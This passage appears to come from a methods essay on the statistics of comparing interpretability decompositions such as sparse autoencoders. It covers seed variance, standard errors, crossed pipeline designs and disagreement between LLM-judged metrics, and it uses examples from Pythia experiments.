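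Whatever its cause, the shift raises or lowers both averages together, so the difference in the last row stays between −0.004 and 0.068, about as much variation as noise in the individual scores would produce. These are two models rather than two decomposition methods, but the arithmetic is the same. A shared pipeline that scores both methods in the same draws removes most of the error. Scoring A in the third draw and B in the fifth would have created a spurious gap of about 0.6.

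A difference can also be clear even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. On Pythia, the standard SAE's average simulation score was 0.154 higher than the Matryoshka SAE's. Even if each average covered only 100 latents, the smallest sample in the study, that gap would be more than three standard errors. But there was only one SAE of each type, so we don't know whether the gap would persist if the SAEs were retrained.

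### Counting the training seeds

The ICC and the lift both require measuring the same component under different conditions. This is impossible across methods, because latent 17 of an SAE has no counterpart among the subcomponents of a weight matrix, or even among the latents of another SAE. Evaluators could match components by the similarity of their vectors, but they would keep only the components that both methods found and discard those that make the methods different. A comparison of methods therefore has to use averages over unpaired samples, which leaves the variation between components in the error.

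Many studies estimate that error by bootstrapping. They draw components from the sample with replacement, recompute the average, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. Bushnaq and colleagues give 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for their average intruder scores. Such an interval measures the variation from sampling components within one fitted decomposition. Because every resample comes from the same run, it doesn't include variation between seeds.

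With *R* training runs per method and *n* components per run, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{n}\right)}$$

Take a difference of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.20 between components, a standard deviation of 0.015 between seeds, and 200 components per run.

| What the evaluator does | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
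|---|---|---|
| One seed per method, seed variation ignored | 0.020 | 2.5 |
| One seed per method, seed variation counted | 0.029 | 1.7 |
| One seed per method, unlimited components | 0.021 | 2.4 |
| Three seeds per method, 67 components from each | 0.023 | 2.1 |
| Three seeds per method, 200 components from each | 0.017 | 3.0 |

Ignoring variation between seeds makes an uncertain result look solid. The third row shows that with one run of each method, the difference can never exceed 2.4 standard errors, however many components are sampled. For the same number of scored components, it is better to use three runs of each method than one.

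The table assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation between seeds. Usually the evaluator has to estimate it from the runs themselves, which is impossible with one run per method and gives only a rough figure with three. With three, a difference therefore needs to be about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 2, to pass the usual 5 per cent test. The difference in the last row just passes, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.003 to 0.097.

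Some methods have no seed to vary, so their seed term is zero. Neurons come with the model, and PCA returns the same directions each time it runs on the same activations. Results for these methods still depend on the one model under study. Retraining an SAE five times on Pythia-160M doesn't show how SAEs would compare with neurons on another model.

### A crossed design for a small team

In a crossed design, every training run goes through every pipeline. A small team could train each of two methods from three seeds, sample 100 components from each run, and score every component in four pipelines, one for each pairing of two judges with two corpora. That gives 600 components and 2,400 scores. If a score takes five calls to a language model, one to write the description and four to test it, the team needs 12,000 calls. Van der Ben and colleagues made about 23,700 calls in about 24 hours for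 their Pythia experiments, so at that rate the scoring would take roughly half a day. Training the six decompositions may well take longer.

The team should vary the choices most likely to favour one method. In a comparison with parameter decomposition, it might vary the firing threshold instead of the corpus, using two values. The team also needs to use the same draws for both methods.

Suppose the averages come out as follows.

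| Pipeline | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, web text | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Judge 2, web text | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Judge 1, code | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Judge 2, code | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.01 |

A leads by 0.03 on average, but almost all of the lead comes from web text. To test this, the team computes how far each run's score drops from web text to code. The average drop is 0.09 for A and 0.04 for B. If the drops vary between runs of one method with a standard deviation of 0.015, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.012 and is clearly real. It is then more useful to report that A leads by about 0.055 on web text and by almost nothing on code than to report the average of 0.03, which is not close to the lead on either.

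The test is this precise because the same components appear under both corpora, so anything that makes a run or a component score high everywhere cancels out of the drop. Components can therefore be paired across pipelines, although they can't be paired across methods. But a component that fires only in code has no score on web text and has to be left out. In van der Ben and colleagues' Pythia experiment, 190 of the 258 latents fired in all four corpora.

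The design supports claims about the pipelines the team tried. Two judges and two corpora are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to represent every pipeline someone else might use. If all four differences had been between 0.04 and 0.06, it would be reasonable to expect a similar lead under a fifth pipeline, but they ranged from −0.01 to 0.06.

A team that can't train each method three times could train several seeds of a smaller version and use the standard deviation from those runs, stating this as an assumption. Averaging scores over saved checkpoints can also reduce noise without further training. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and scored every run at nine checkpoints. For the description score, differences between variants made up 16 per cent of the variance, seeds 11 per cent and checkpoints 72 per cent. The checkpoint figure includes real improvement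 during training as well as noise, so only late checkpoints, where the decomposition has nearly stopped changing, are suitable for averaging. On nine of the 34 measures he tested, a different variant came first with each seed. Chance alone could produce that many, but the result still shows that a single run can establish little about how similar SAEs compare.

### When the metrics disagree

Four metrics in four pipelines give 16 chances to find a difference. If two methods were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one test would show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level 56 per cent of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose one main metric before scoring anything, based on what the components are for, and treat the others as supporting evidence.

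Many apparent disagreements are too small to need explaining. In van der Ben and colleagues' Pythia results, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.154 below the standard SAE on simulation and 0.020 above it on detection. The simulation gap is several standard errors wide, but the detection gap is at most about two, before accounting for variation between seeds, so it is compatible with no difference. Comparisons should exclude metrics on which every method scores close to chance or close to the maximum, regardless of which method scores higher.

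Metrics disagree more when the methods being compared are similar. Chanin compared how different SAEBench metrics ranked the same four SAEs. When the SAEs had different designs or sparsity levels, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, or almost no agreement. If the main metric shows a small lead and the differences on the others scatter around zero, the methods are probably too close for these metrics to separate.

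Counting the metrics that favour each method is a poor way to settle a disagreement between metrics, because some of them measure nearly the same thing. Detection and purity both depend on whether a judge thinks that firing passages fit the description, so a vague description that suits one method's passages could raise its scores on both. When two metrics favour different methods by clear margins, the evaluator should report both differences with their intervals and look for the cause. A method that leads on the intruder test but trails on detection may need a better explainer. In the reverse case, the lead on detection may come from passages that are easy to tell apart by topic.
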